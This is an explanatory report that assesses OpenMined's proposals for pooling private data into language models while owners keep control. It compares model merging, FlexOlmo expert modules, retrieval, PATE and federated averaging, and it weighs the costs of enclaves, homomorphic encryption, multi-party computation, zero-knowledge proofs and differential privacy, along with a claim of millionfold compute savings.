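OpenMined suggests separating the two kinds of knowledge with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one source can change a model, usually by capping each contribution and adding random noise. The shared part of the model can still learn grammar, because every source contains it, but not a secret manufacturing process that appears in only one company's data. The system would store that process separately, under the company's control.

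The cases in between are harder. If only three hospitals in a hundred have treated a rare disease, the filter may discard what those three have in common, although a doctor would want to learn from all of them. OpenMined cites methods that each relate to one or two of the three hypotheses, but no experiment that tests all three together.

### Reordering hidden units before merging

Separately trained networks have incompatible weights partly because their hidden units, which compute the intermediate values between input and output, can be in different orders. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) addressed this problem.

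The order of the hidden units in a layer doesn't change what a network computes, but it does affect the result of averaging two networks' weights. Suppose model A has two hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its weighted input is negative. One has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, and the other has an incoming weight of −1 and an outgoing weight of 4. For an input of 1, the model outputs 6. Model B has the same two units in the opposite order, so it also outputs 6. Averaging the weights position by position gives two identical units, each with an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 3.5, and the merged model outputs 3.5. Swapping B's units before averaging would have given 6.

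More generally, let W₁ be the weights leading into a layer and W₂ the weights leading out of it. For any matrix P that only reorders units, replacing the weights with

PW₁ and W₂Pᵀ

leaves the network's output unchanged. ResNet50, a common image-recognition network, has about 10^55,109 such reorderings, so nobody can try them all. The fastest method that Ainsworth and colleagues tested looks for the order that brings B's weights closest to A's. It improves one layer at a time until nothing changes, which takes seconds to minutes. It needs no training data, so separate owners would only have to share their weights.

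To test the result, the researchers measured the loss along a straight line from one model's weights to the other's. They defined the barrier as the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of the two models. When the networks were wide enough, the barrier fell to zero on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. On ImageNet, reordering removed only 67% of the barrier. Narrow networks also kept a barrier, perhaps because equivalent networks can differ in ways other than order. The toy model in the first section, for example, had opposite signs, which no reordering can fix.

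In this work's zero-barrier experiments, both models had trained on the same dataset, so each was already as good as joint training could make it. The zero barrier means that merging did no harm, but it doesn't show that the merged model learned from more data. OpenMined nonetheless cites the work as evidence that separately trained models can merge "without accuracy loss", which would challenge the need for joint training.

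In one experiment, Ainsworth and colleagues merged two models trained on separate parts of CIFAR-100, a dataset of images in 100 classes. One model trained on 80% of the images from half the classes and 20% of the images from the rest, and the other trained on the remaining images. The merged model had a lower loss than either model, but not a higher accuracy. It did worse than an ensemble of the two models and worse than one model trained on all the images.

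Merging many models is harder still. Ainsworth and colleagues' method for more than two models aligns each one in turn with the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that averaging models that don't yet match usually produces a bad network, which makes a poor target. It proposes merging models in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, so eight owners' models would take three rounds.

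### Merging models that share a starting point

Many recent methods avoid the alignment problem by starting every model from the same trained base. In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) treats merging these models as a separate problem from merging models with different starting weights. Each owner's training produces an update, which is the difference between the new weights and the base model's. Merging means averaging or adding these updates.

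Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M-Loss*, explain why this works when updates are small. A common type of hidden unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs on unchanged. If two models both give the unit a positive input, or both a negative one, averaging before the unit gives the same result as averaging after it. Merging differs from an ensemble only when the inputs fall on opposite sides of zero. If inputs in the base model range from −k to k, and each owner's training typically shifts them by a much smaller amount σ, the expected difference is proportional to

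σ²/k

Doubling the size of the updates therefore roughly quadruples the error. This is a problem for pooling unusual data, because an owner whose data would add the most to a model probably also needs the largest update.

Experiments suggest the same. For *Will it Merge?* (2026), Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues trained separate small updates to correct individual facts that a 3-billion-parameter model had got wrong. They kept the 639 updates that worked and merged them in random groups. The corrections that still worked after merging tended to be for facts the base model had almost got right. In a second experiment, with 81 language tasks, merging hurt performance most on tasks where the base model had been weakest. Merging is therefore least reliable for adding new knowledge, which is the main reason to want other people's data.

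Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, compared merging with joint training. They trained separate 1.7-billion-parameter models on seven kinds of data and merged them in various proportions. They also trained 96 models on mixtures of the data. The best merged models reached 101% of the jointly trained models' scores on general tests, 82% on programming and 73% on mathematics.

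These percentages overstate the benefit of merging, because they include what the models had already learned from their shared base. The set-up also helped, because half of each model's training text was general text and the seven models together processed seven times as many tokens as one jointly trained model. Li and colleagues use merging only to find a good data mixture with little compute, then train a single model on it.

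The clearest result against merging comes from a test on a much smaller model. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P (2026) used a 421-million-parameter model that chooses from a list of answers instead of writing text. They trained four specialists from the same base, each with one extra kind of training example, such as personnel requests or very long inputs. They then measured how much of the specialists' gains each combination kept on average.

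| Combination | Gains kept | Change in general accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training on all examples, two models | 120% and 116% | +0.3 and +0.9 |
| TIES merging | 64% | +1.5 |
| Average of the weights | 52% | +1.7 |
| Sum of the updates | 42% | −9.0 |
| Ensembles of predictions | 26% to 54% | – |

TIES merging keeps only the largest changes in each update. When updates would change a weight in opposite directions, it picks the direction with the larger total change and averages the changes in that direction. This reduces conflicts, but the jointly trained models still did far better than the merged ones, and even beat the specialists at their own skills.

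The ensembles did badly because each skill had been trained into only one of the four specialists, and averaging diluted that model's answers with those of the other three. This problem doesn't arise when all members train on the same text.

The percentages are uncertain. The 95% interval for the plain average runs from 38% to 64%, and another language model wrote and labelled all the test questions. The specialists also shared roughly four fifths of their training examples with the plain model, which should have made merging easier than it would be for owners whose data doesn't overlap.

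Merging also counts against the hypothesis that developers can divide knowledge by source. Averaging weights is a form of addition, and OpenMined itself argues that addition hides where information came from. A developer who keeps every owner's update can recompute the average without one owner's update, but can't tell from the merged weights what each owner contributed to an answer.

### How FlexOlmo combines expert modules

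Expert modules keep each source's knowledge in its own set of weights. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) builds on two earlier designs. Branch-Train-Merge trains copies of one model on different data and averages their predictions, giving more weight to the copies that best predict the text at hand. Branch-Train-MiX combines the copies into a mixture of experts, keeping each copy's feedforward layers, which process each token separately, as an expert and averaging the remaining layers. It then trains the whole model on everyone's data, which is impossible if the owners can't pool it.

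FlexOlmo skips that final step. Ai2 first trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of web text. Every owner starts from a copy of this model, which serves as an anchor.

The owner then builds a model with two experts, both copied from the public model's feedforward layers. The owner freezes one expert and the attention layers and trains only the other expert, using 50 billion tokens of private text, so that it learns to work alongside the public one. Because all owners' experts learn to work with the same frozen model, they should also work with each other. When the researchers left out this part of the training, the combined model's average score was 38.8, barely above the public model's 36.9.

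The combined model also needs a router, which decides which experts process each token. Every expert has a routing vector rᵢ. If x is the model's internal representation of a token, the router calculates the score rᵢ·x for each expert, selects the k experts with the highest scores, and outputs

y = Σ softmax(rᵢ·x) Mᵢ(x)

where Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights.

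In an ordinary mixture of experts, the router has to train on all the data. In FlexOlmo, each owner starts with a routing vector that numerically summarizes its documents, then refines it while training its expert. To combine the experts, the developer only has to put the vectors together. But each expert has been trained only alongside the public one, never alongside other owners' experts. FlexOlmo therefore subtracts a small amount from each owner's score, so that an expert has to outscore the public one by a margin.

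Owners can also pick out public documents that resemble their private ones, and the developer uses these public documents to tune the router. This raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.8.

The developer can withdraw a source by deleting its expert and routing vector, without retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news, but its other scores hardly changed. If the developer has tuned the router, though, the remaining vectors may carry a slight trace of the deleted expert, because tuning adjusted them while that expert was present.

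### How FlexOlmo compares with joint training

Shi and colleagues compared joint training with a version of FlexOlmo that had four experts: the public model and one each for mathematics, code and educational text. The last column of the table gives each method's improvement over the public model as a share of the improvement from joint training on all the data.

| Method | Average score | Share of the improvement |
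|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 0% |
| Average of the weights | 39.6 | 18% |
| Branch-Train-MiX, with final training on public text only | 40.0 | 21% |
| Weighted average of the weights | 42.2 | 36% |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 | 45% |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 75% |
| Joint training, half the data | 46.3 | 64% |
| Joint training, all the data | 51.5 | 100% |

FlexOlmo beat a joint model trained with the same amount of compute, which was enough to train the joint model on only half the data. The joint model trained on all the data beat FlexOlmo but used twice as much compute, so part of its lead may come from the extra compute rather than from pooling the data. Still, a developer who was allowed to pool the data would probably use all of it.

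The average hides large differences between subjects.

| Tests | Public model | FlexOlmo | Joint training, all the data | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.1 | 50.7 | 53.4 | 94% |
| Programming | 1.0 | 17.3 | 27.0 | 63% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 35.6 | 47.1 | 54.4 | 61% |
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 57.0 | 59.9 | 63.1 | 48% |

Mathematics accounts for about half of FlexOlmo's average gain. Without it, FlexOlmo's share of the improvement falls from 75% to 62%. This is probably because one expert had learned nearly everything the mathematics tests required, while the other tests draw on several sources. Joint training lets a model connect what it learns from different sources. On programming, for instance, the joint model beat even the expert trained only on code, which scored 22.4.

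The mathematics result supports the view that a small amount of specialized data can be very valuable. The mathematics expert was trained on its data three times, which implies only about 17 billion distinct tokens. But the data included collections of mathematics problems, so it closely resembled the tests.

The full version also has experts for news, creative writing, academic papers and Reddit posts. It has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for each token. It raised the average score on a wider set of tests from 42.4 to 52.4, but Shi and colleagues did not train a joint model of this size for comparison. They report an average improvement of 41% over the public model, but their average scores rose by only 24% in this version and 30% in the smaller one.

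In another test, FlexOlmo added mathematics and code experts to an early version of Ai2's OLMo 2 that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. The combined model scored 52.8, compared with 49.8 for the finished OLMo 2, which had received the same amount of further training as a single model. So separate training can beat joint training if the combined system is bigger, though FlexOlmo took 2.5 times as much compute to run.

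Ai2 held all of these "private" datasets itself, and they covered clearly different subjects, which makes it easy to route a question to the right expert. Eight hospitals with similar records would be a harder case, because their routing vectors would be nearly the same and each expert would have learned much the same things from an eighth of the records.

FlexOlmo is good evidence that developers can divide source-specific knowledge by source. It provides much less evidence about the other two hypotheses, because its general knowledge comes from a public model rather than from filtering private data. That model also stays frozen, so no owner's data improves the shared part.

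Sharing an expert also reveals a little of the data it was trained on. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and gave models the first 32 tokens of each, with ten attempts to continue it. FlexOlmo reproduced the continuation almost exactly for 0.7% of the documents. The rate was 1.6% for an ordinary model trained on the same data and 0.1% for the public model, which was not trained on the documents. For sensitive data, the researchers recommend training the expert with differential privacy.

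### Successors to FlexOlmo

The size of the experts limits how many owners FlexOlmo can include. Each added expert has about 4.3 billion parameters, so a thousand owners would add 4.3 trillion, nearly three times the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. *FlexMoRE* (2026) keeps the public model at full size but replaces each owner's expert with a smaller low-rank adapter, a compressed version of the changes that the owner's training made.

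*Train separately, merge together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to the later training stages, in which models learn to follow instructions and use software tools. Freezing the shared layers no longer worked. An expert trained to use tools scored 20.3 on tool use, about the same as the 19.6 of a model without that training. According to the technical report, the expert failed because it could not learn to represent new tokens while the shared layers were frozen. The researchers therefore let each expert's training change the shared layers too, then averaged the resulting versions of those layers.

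This comes closer than FlexOlmo to testing whether general parts learned from different sources can be combined. But the experts lost much of their general ability unless they trained on general data alongside their own, so their shared layers had not learned from separate data alone.

Danish Foundation Models, a project that develops open language models for Danish, has based its own architecture on FlexOlmo, according to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026). The aim is to draw on expertise from across Denmark without moving sensitive data.

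### Keeping knowledge in a searchable database

OpenMined proposes keeping source-specific knowledge in databases and retrieving it when the model makes a prediction. The system stores each passage of text with a vector that represents its content, then finds the passages with the most relevant vectors and passes them to the model. OpenMined's main examples are RETRO and ATLAS, two designs from 2022.

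OpenMined reports that RETRO matched GPT-3 with 25 times fewer parameters (7.5 billion versus 175 billion, which is closer to 23 times fewer). The smaller network doesn't mean that RETRO needed less text, because the text moved from the weights into a database of trillions of tokens. The comparison also leaves out the work of storing and searching that database. GPT-3 was also easier to match than its size suggests, since it dates from 2020, before the Chinchilla results showed that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they trained on.

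The RETRO comparison also didn't involve separate data owners. In principle, retrieval suits them well because an owner can withdraw a document by deleting it, and the system can list the passages it used for each answer. This makes retrieval the most direct way to divide knowledge by source. But the network that reads the passages still needs training data to learn language and reasoning, and RETRO gives no evidence about whether several owners' networks could jointly supply those skills.

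Retrieval also can't replace everything that training does. Looking up a few patients' records can help a doctor with a similar case, but it can't uncover a warning sign that only becomes visible across 100,000 patients. Finding that sign requires training a model, or doing a statistical analysis, on all the patients' records.

### Teacher votes and federated averaging

PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, combines models' answers instead of their weights. Each owner trains a model, called a teacher, on its own data. The teachers then vote on labels for a set of public examples, and the system adds random noise to the vote counts. A new model, the student, learns from the winning labels without access to any private data.

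PATE is close to the filter that OpenMined wants for general knowledge, since the student learns only what many teachers agree on. It has the same weakness with rare knowledge. If three hospitals in a hundred recognize a disease, the other 97 will outvote them. OpenMined also says PATE provides attribution, because each teacher belongs to one source. But PATE adds noise to hide whether any single teacher affected the result, so nobody can trace the student's answers back to a source.

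In federated averaging, each data owner trains a copy of a shared model for a short time and sends the changed weights to a central server. The server averages them and sends the result back for the next round. Unlike one-off merging, repeated averaging stops the copies from drifting far apart, but the owners have to stay in contact throughout training. Shi and colleagues attribute the method's limited use for language models to the burden of that coordination and to lower performance.

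The loss of performance comes mainly from uneven data. If one owner has mostly handwritten threes and another mostly eights, their copies of the model learn to favour different answers, and averaging the weights gives a poor compromise. OpenMined cites an experiment in which uneven data cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 98.69% to 96.29%, nearly tripling the errors. PATE reached 98.5% accuracy, compared with 99.2% without privacy protection, so it made almost twice as many errors.

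Both results come from MNIST, which is so easy that we can learn little from them about language models. By OpenMined's figures, a program that compares each new digit with stored examples gets 97.2% right, better than federated averaging on uneven data. The tests have only ten possible answers, and every owner's images are of handwritten digits. Data from hospitals, law firms and laboratories would differ far more, so accuracy could fall much further.

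### Results by method

The scores in the table come from different tests, so they cannot be compared across rows. Scale refers only to the results described above, and researchers may have tested some of the older methods on larger problems elsewhere.

| Method | What owners share | Result against joint training | Largest scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git Re-Basin | Weights | Worse when the data was split | Two image networks; CIFAR-100 for split data |
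| Merging from a shared base | Weights | 52% to 64% of specialists' gains kept, against 116% to 120% | 7 billion parameters per model, four datasets |
| Branch-Train-Merge | Complete models | 45% of the improvement | 7 billion parameters per model, eight datasets |
| FlexOlmo | Expert and routing vector | 75% of the improvement, with four datasets | 37 billion parameters, eight datasets |
| RETRO | Searchable text | Not tested with separate owners; matched a larger model | 7.5 billion parameters, trillions of tokens in the database |
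| PATE | Votes on public examples | 98.5% accuracy, against 99.2% | Handwritten digits |
| Federated averaging | Weights, in every round | 96.29% accuracy on uneven data, against 98.69% | Handwritten digits |

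## Could data owners contribute without giving up control?

Data owners could keep much of the control they want, but only if AI systems store each source's knowledge separately and the owners trust secure hardware. Protection by cryptography alone still makes large language models thousands of times slower. In ordinary models, nobody can trace predictions to their sources well enough to pay data owners for each prediction.

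### Two requirements and two obstacles

Attribution-based control requires that data owners choose which predictions their data supports and that users choose their sources. Trask and Strahm present these as criteria for any AI system, whatever technology it uses.

*AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* names two obstacles. The first is that owners can't take back a copy of their data once they have shared it. The same is true of a trained model, since anyone who has the weights can use everything the model learned.

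The second obstacle is that training mixes all sources in the same weights. The position paper estimates that influence could travel along up to (wn)^t paths in a model with w weights trained on n examples for t steps. Even a model with one weight and ten examples would have 100,000 paths after five steps.

Besides keeping each source's knowledge separate, OpenMined wants owners to respond to queries over a network instead of handing over files.

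### One hospital's records, from training to an answer

A hospital that wants its cancer records to help doctors but not insurers could start with a public model and train a separate module on its records, as data owners do in FlexOlmo. It could rent chips from a cloud company and use a secure enclave to stop that company from reading the records. Differential privacy would limit what the module can memorize about any one patient. The hospital could then allow only verified oncologists to use the module.

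An oncologist asks about an unusual tumour and selects hospitals as her only sources. The system encrypts her question and sends it to a hospital's enclave, which checks her credentials and runs the hospital's module. Secure multi-party computation can combine the module's output with other hospitals' outputs without revealing any individual output. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the hospital ran the module it promised to run. If an insurer asks the same question, the system leaves this module out.

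The hospital cannot control an answer after it leaves the system. The oncologist could forward it to an insurer, or someone with valid credentials could ask thousands of questions and use the answers to train a new model. The hospital can limit the number of questions, but it cannot recall answers already given.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the computer's operator can't read it. Before sending any records, a hospital can check a report, signed by the hardware, that identifies the software running inside. The hospital still has to trust the chip makers, and an enclave doesn't stop a model from revealing records in its answers.

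*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same machine with and without this protection. With a good configuration, the protected models processed 1% to 3% less text per second, and training was 10% to 13% slower. Unsuitable settings, including some defaults, increased the slowdown to between 30% and 40%.

The chips calculate as fast as before. The delay comes from encrypting the traffic between them and from sending them commands, each of which takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. Bundling all the commands for a step into one removes most of that delay.

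Asad and Grunseid work at a company called Confidential.ai and did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker. But their speeds are plausible. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured a 4% to 8% loss of speed on NVIDIA's older H100 chips. Enclaves without a graphics chip are far slower, mainly because ordinary processors are slower than graphics chips. In *SpliTEE* (2026), an ordinary processor took 13 times as long as an unprotected graphics chip, or 14 times as long when it used an enclave.

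### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return a result that only the key holder can read. In a simple version for addition, a user hides 3 and 4 by adding the secret numbers 20 and 30, then sends 23 and 34. The server returns their sum, 57, and the user subtracts 50 to get 7.

Practical schemes also allow multiplication, but an encrypted number can go through only a limited number of multiplications before the server has to refresh it, which is slow. The schemes can't directly calculate some functions that language models need, so developers replace these with polynomials. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that these replacements raised the loss only slightly, from 2.539 to 2.549, in a small test without encryption.

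Speed is the main problem. Fan and colleagues needed 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on one H100. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to 94.5 seconds, or 25.3 seconds on eight chips. Writing an answer takes longer because the model produces one token at a time. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) needed just under 100 seconds per token, so a 300-token answer would take about eight hours.

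In Fan and colleagues' system, the server can read the model's weights. Such a system would hide the oncologist's question from the hospital, but a cloud company that ran the hospital's module could read the module's weights.

Trask and Strahm also propose using homomorphic encryption to add up owners' model pieces during training, which takes far less computation than running a whole model. But adding the pieces mixes the sources again, which is what attribution-based control is supposed to avoid.

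### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation splits each number into random-looking shares and gives them to different servers. The number 7 could become 52 and −45, and neither share alone reveals it. The servers can add shares without communicating, but multiplications and comparisons require messages between them. If the servers' operators pool their shares, they can reconstruct all the data.

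*FuseFSS* (2026) tested this with two servers in the same place. Processing 128 tokens with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, took 1.07 seconds and required 0.78 gigabytes of messages and 11.9 gigabytes of single-use keys. For BERT-base, another small model, the projected time rises from 1.1 seconds to 9.9 seconds over a long-distance connection.

Larger models are much slower. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a system called PUMA needed about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Comet* (2025) found that communication took over 90% of the time in a similar test. More participants slow the process further, and *Federated Inference* (2026) measured this slowdown even with tiny networks.

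The overhead would be lower than these figures in Trask and Strahm's design, because it uses the method only to combine the owners' outputs. The models themselves would run in enclaves.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation ran correctly without revealing its inputs or the model's weights. Proofs are slow to produce but quick to check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested a system called zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving took 104 seconds on ordinary processors for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 526 seconds for a larger one, with only 16 tokens of text.

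Researchers are trying to reduce this by checking only part of each computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied sampled proofs to models with up to 70 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a method that records a whole run in under 6 milliseconds, but the method relies on weaker assumptions, and its proofs contain some of the model's weights, which the hospital would want to hide.

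None of these proofs can show that the hospital's records were accurate in the first place.

### Differential privacy

Encryption protects data during a computation, while differential privacy limits what the result reveals. It requires that, for every possible set of results and every patient,

P(result with the patient's record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, including a patient's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely.

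The guarantee weakens with each use of the records, because the values of ε add up. If the hospital answered 100 questions directly from its records, each with an ε of 0.1, the total could reach 10, which guarantees almost no privacy. Training the module once with differential privacy avoids this, because later answers don't use the records again.

Training with differential privacy makes models less accurate. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes the largest open-weight language model trained this way from the start. Its developers detected no memorized training text, but the model performed worse than models trained without this protection.

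### The comparison with HTTPS

Trask and Strahm write that the overhead of these technologies is comparable to that of HTTPS, the encryption that protects web pages, but they give no figures. HTTPS usually adds one exchange of messages when a connection opens, which typically takes tens of milliseconds. After that, it adds very little time. By Asad and Grunseid's figures, one processor core can encrypt 13.9 gigabytes a second with a method that HTTPS commonly uses, so encrypting a 2-megabyte page takes about 0.14 milliseconds.

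For language models, a rough baseline is the time an H100 needs to read the weights from memory. An 8-billion-parameter model is about 16 gigabytes, and the chip reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so one run takes about 5 milliseconds. Real systems are somewhat slower, which would make the slowdowns in the table smaller.

| Protection | Measured cost | Approximate slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, well configured | 1% to 8% less text per second | 1.01 to 1.09 times |
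| Homomorphic encryption, 128-token prompt | 94.5 seconds | 19,000 times |
| Homomorphic encryption, one new token | Just under 100 seconds | 20,000 times |
| Multi-party computation, one new token | About 5 minutes | 5,000 times |
| Zero-knowledge proof, one run | 388 seconds | 4,000 times |

PUMA ran on ordinary processors, so the figure for multi-party computation allows for a 13-fold difference in speed between those and graphics chips. The figure for zero-knowledge proofs is based on an assumed time of a tenth of a second for the unprotected run. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 times for homomorphic encryption, which fits the estimates here.

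Trask and Strahm's statement is therefore reasonable for well-configured enclaves, but it is wrong by a factor of thousands for using cryptography to run or prove large models. A developer could build an affordable system mainly from enclaves, but data owners would then depend on the chip makers' security.

### Tracing influence in ordinary models

Paying owners for each prediction would be simpler if developers could trace influence in the models they already have. The most direct method is to retrain a model many times on random parts of the data and see how a prediction changes. Researchers then fit a formula such as

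g(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

where xᵢ is 1 if the training data included example i and −1 if it didn't. The score aᵢ estimates the example's influence.

Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel note in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) that one such study trained three million small image networks. This approach requires far too much computation for large language models. Influence functions avoid retraining by estimating each example's effect from the trained model, but they rest on mathematical assumptions that often fail for neural networks. TRAK, a method from 2023, approximates the network with a simpler model, but may still need several training runs for reasonable accuracy.

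Even accurate scores would be an awkward basis for payment. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease correctly if it has trained on either of two hospitals' records. Adding one hospital's records helps only when the other's are missing, so each hospital's average effect is one half, and the two would split the payment equally. But a developer that had both sets of records could drop either one without making the model worse, so neither hospital could bargain for much.

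Owners would also have to trust whoever calculates the scores. Karchmer and colleagues point out that a developer could halve every score and so pay half as much. They designed a check that requires retraining the model repeatedly. The number of retrainings grows with 1/ε², where ε now means the permitted error, and does not depend on the size of the dataset. An error of 0.1 would require on the order of 100 retrainings, which no hospital could afford for a large language model.

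This kind of tracing isn't reliable enough to be the basis for paying data owners per prediction. Separate modules make such payments more practical, because the system can answer a question with and without the hospital's module and compare the results. That takes one extra run per source instead of a new round of training. Two hospitals with similar records would still have little bargaining power.

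### Would control bring owners in?

Trask and Strahm expect owners to share data if they can earn money each time it is useful, much as musicians earn royalties. Some evidence suggests that control matters. OpenMined reports that major medical institutions often turn down AI partnerships over privacy and control. According to a study cited in the position paper, many barriers to accessing medical data stem from concerns about attribution and control.

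But keeping control of data would not remove every reason to withhold it. In the EU, a hospital needs a legal basis to train a model on patients' records, even on its own computers. Companies may also earn more by keeping data to themselves. Trask and Strahm observe that Meta, Apple and Google tend to use their data internally instead of selling it. The new system would let a company refuse its rivals' queries, but a rival could still benefit from queries made by someone else.

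The income from contributing data might not cover the cost of preparing it. If AI developers paid $10 billion a year and the world's 360 million companies shared it equally, each would receive about $28 a year. Owners of rare and valuable data would get far more, and most of the others would have little reason to take part.

Experience with federated learning, in which the data stays with its owners, also suggests that control is only part of the problem. The position paper acknowledges that adoption remains limited because federated systems are complex, work poorly together and need strong governance. It argues that, unlike attribution-based control, they still leave one party in charge of the finished model. The distinction is fair, but attribution-based control would be at least as complex.

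Direct licensing is simpler and works with ordinary models. A contract can restrict how a developer uses the data, though the owner can't easily verify compliance or withdraw the data's influence after training. The position paper argues that individual deals can't scale to a million times more data. They may not need to, since a language model would learn little from most of that data, and a few large publishers or archives can each supply a lot of good text in one deal. The case for attribution-based control is stronger for medical records and other data that owners wouldn't license at any realistic price.

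### The ARPANET-style programme

Trask and Strahm think companies lack the incentive to build a shared network, so their plan, modelled on ARPANET and its successor NSFNET, gives the work to three US agencies:

- DARPA, the defence research agency, would have a small team assemble and test a working system.
- The National Science Foundation would subsidize early users, on the condition that they adopted it across their whole institution.
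- NIST, the federal standards agency, would develop technical standards and promote them internationally.

Some smaller efforts already exist. OpenMined is developing free software for a network that would let owners share insights from their private data, and the Danish project based on FlexOlmo also aims to leave sensitive data in place.

The comparison with ARPANET makes the task look easier than it is. Trask and Strahm say the components exist and only need assembling, but the three hypotheses in OpenMined's position paper still need testing. A cheaper first step would be for a few hospitals to train separate modules on one disease and compare the combined system with a model trained jointly on the same records.

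## Could combining models cut the compute AI needs a millionfold?

Combining models accounts for a factor of only 3.5 in the best-known argument that AI needs about a million times less compute than it uses. Nearly all the rest depends on using a far smaller part of the model for each token, and the argument's proponent guessed how small that part could be from the number of books in libraries. In tests, models that work this way have cut compute about sevenfold, and the saving appears to level off.

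### Three sources of waste

In *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*, Trask calls a 100,000-fold to 10-million-fold reduction in compute "very plausible". (GPUs are the graphics chips that run most AI.) He is one of the two OpenMined authors who made the claim about a million times more data.

Trask compares a language model to a librarian. A dense model, such as GPT-3, uses all its parameters for every token, like a librarian who is asked for the rules of chess and reads every book in the building to produce one word, then reads them all again for the next. A mixture of experts is like a librarian who searches only one section. He thinks later designs could go straight to the right book, then to the right page.

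Models also have to learn how to organize knowledge while they absorb it. Trask likens this to shelving books in a language the librarian can't read, which takes far more shelves than the books eventually need. He estimates the excess at 10 to 40 times, citing research on distillation and on pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little.

Finally, he says developers train a new model from scratch when they want to extend their best one. They could instead merge models, retrieve facts from a database, or keep a small "cognitive core" of language and reasoning that rarely needs retraining. This is the only part of his argument that involves combining models.

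### The formula

Trask assumes that training takes 5/7 of a leading developer's compute, which leaves 2/7 for running models. If training almost disappears, and the other two savings apply to what is left, the low estimate is

1 / (2/7 × 1/4,000 × 1/10) = 140,000

and the high estimate is

1 / (2/7 × 1/39,000,000 × 1/40) = 5.46 billion

| Source of the saving | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
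| Ending retraining | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Using less of the model for each token | 4,000 | 39,000,000 |
| Removing excess parameters | 10 | 40 |
| All three multiplied | 140,000 | 5,460,000,000 |

If developers went on retraining as they do now, the low estimate would still be 40,000.

The other two savings also overlap. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and its compute depends on how many it uses. Removing excess parameters that a token doesn't use saves memory but no computation for that token. The factor of 10 to 40 therefore applies in full only if the parameters each token uses contain as large a share of excess as the rest.

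### Do the library figures support the range?

Trask supposes that DeepSeek's models divide the world's library into 50 sections. An average US library has 116,481 items and the world has about 130 million different books, so he puts between 1,933 and 2.6 million books in each section. He then assumes 100 to 300 pages per book and concludes that compute could plausibly be cut by a factor of 4,000 to 39 million, beyond the 25- to 50-fold cut he credits to DeepSeek.

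The range doesn't follow from these numbers. Dividing 116,481 by 50 gives 2,330, not 1,933. Even with 1,933, multiplying books by pages gives 193,000 to 780 million. Trask may have divided by DeepSeek's saving to get his lower figures, but he had already accounted for the saving by starting from a single section. Later, he suggests 100 to 10,000 books per section, which gives a third range.

| Inputs | Sparsity factor | Total saving |
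|---|---|---|
| Range used in the formula | 4,000 to 39 million | 140,000 to 5.5 billion |
| Books per section × pages per book | 193,000 to 780 million | 6.8 million to 109 billion |
| 100 to 10,000 books per section × pages per book | 10,000 to 3 million | 350,000 to 420 million |

Trask concedes that the estimate rests on intuition. He considers libraries a reasonable basis for an order of magnitude, but not for an accurate figure. In the copy on OpenMined's website, he polls readers on how much of human knowledge the chess question requires, with answers from 0.1% down to less than 0.00001%. Those answers span a factor of more than 10,000, as does his own estimate.

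The analogy also treats parameters like books. Someone who wants the rules of chess can ignore a history of the Ottoman Empire, but a model may have learned some of its grammar from that history, and it needs grammar to answer. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, about 3% of its total, so it already has the kind of saving that Trask credits to DeepSeek. The cognitive core that Trask says nearly every answer needs would have to fit into 12 million parameters if the model used 4,000 times fewer per token, and into about 1,300 if it used 39 million times fewer.

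### What ending retraining would save

The split of 5/7 and 2/7 fits OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on running its models.

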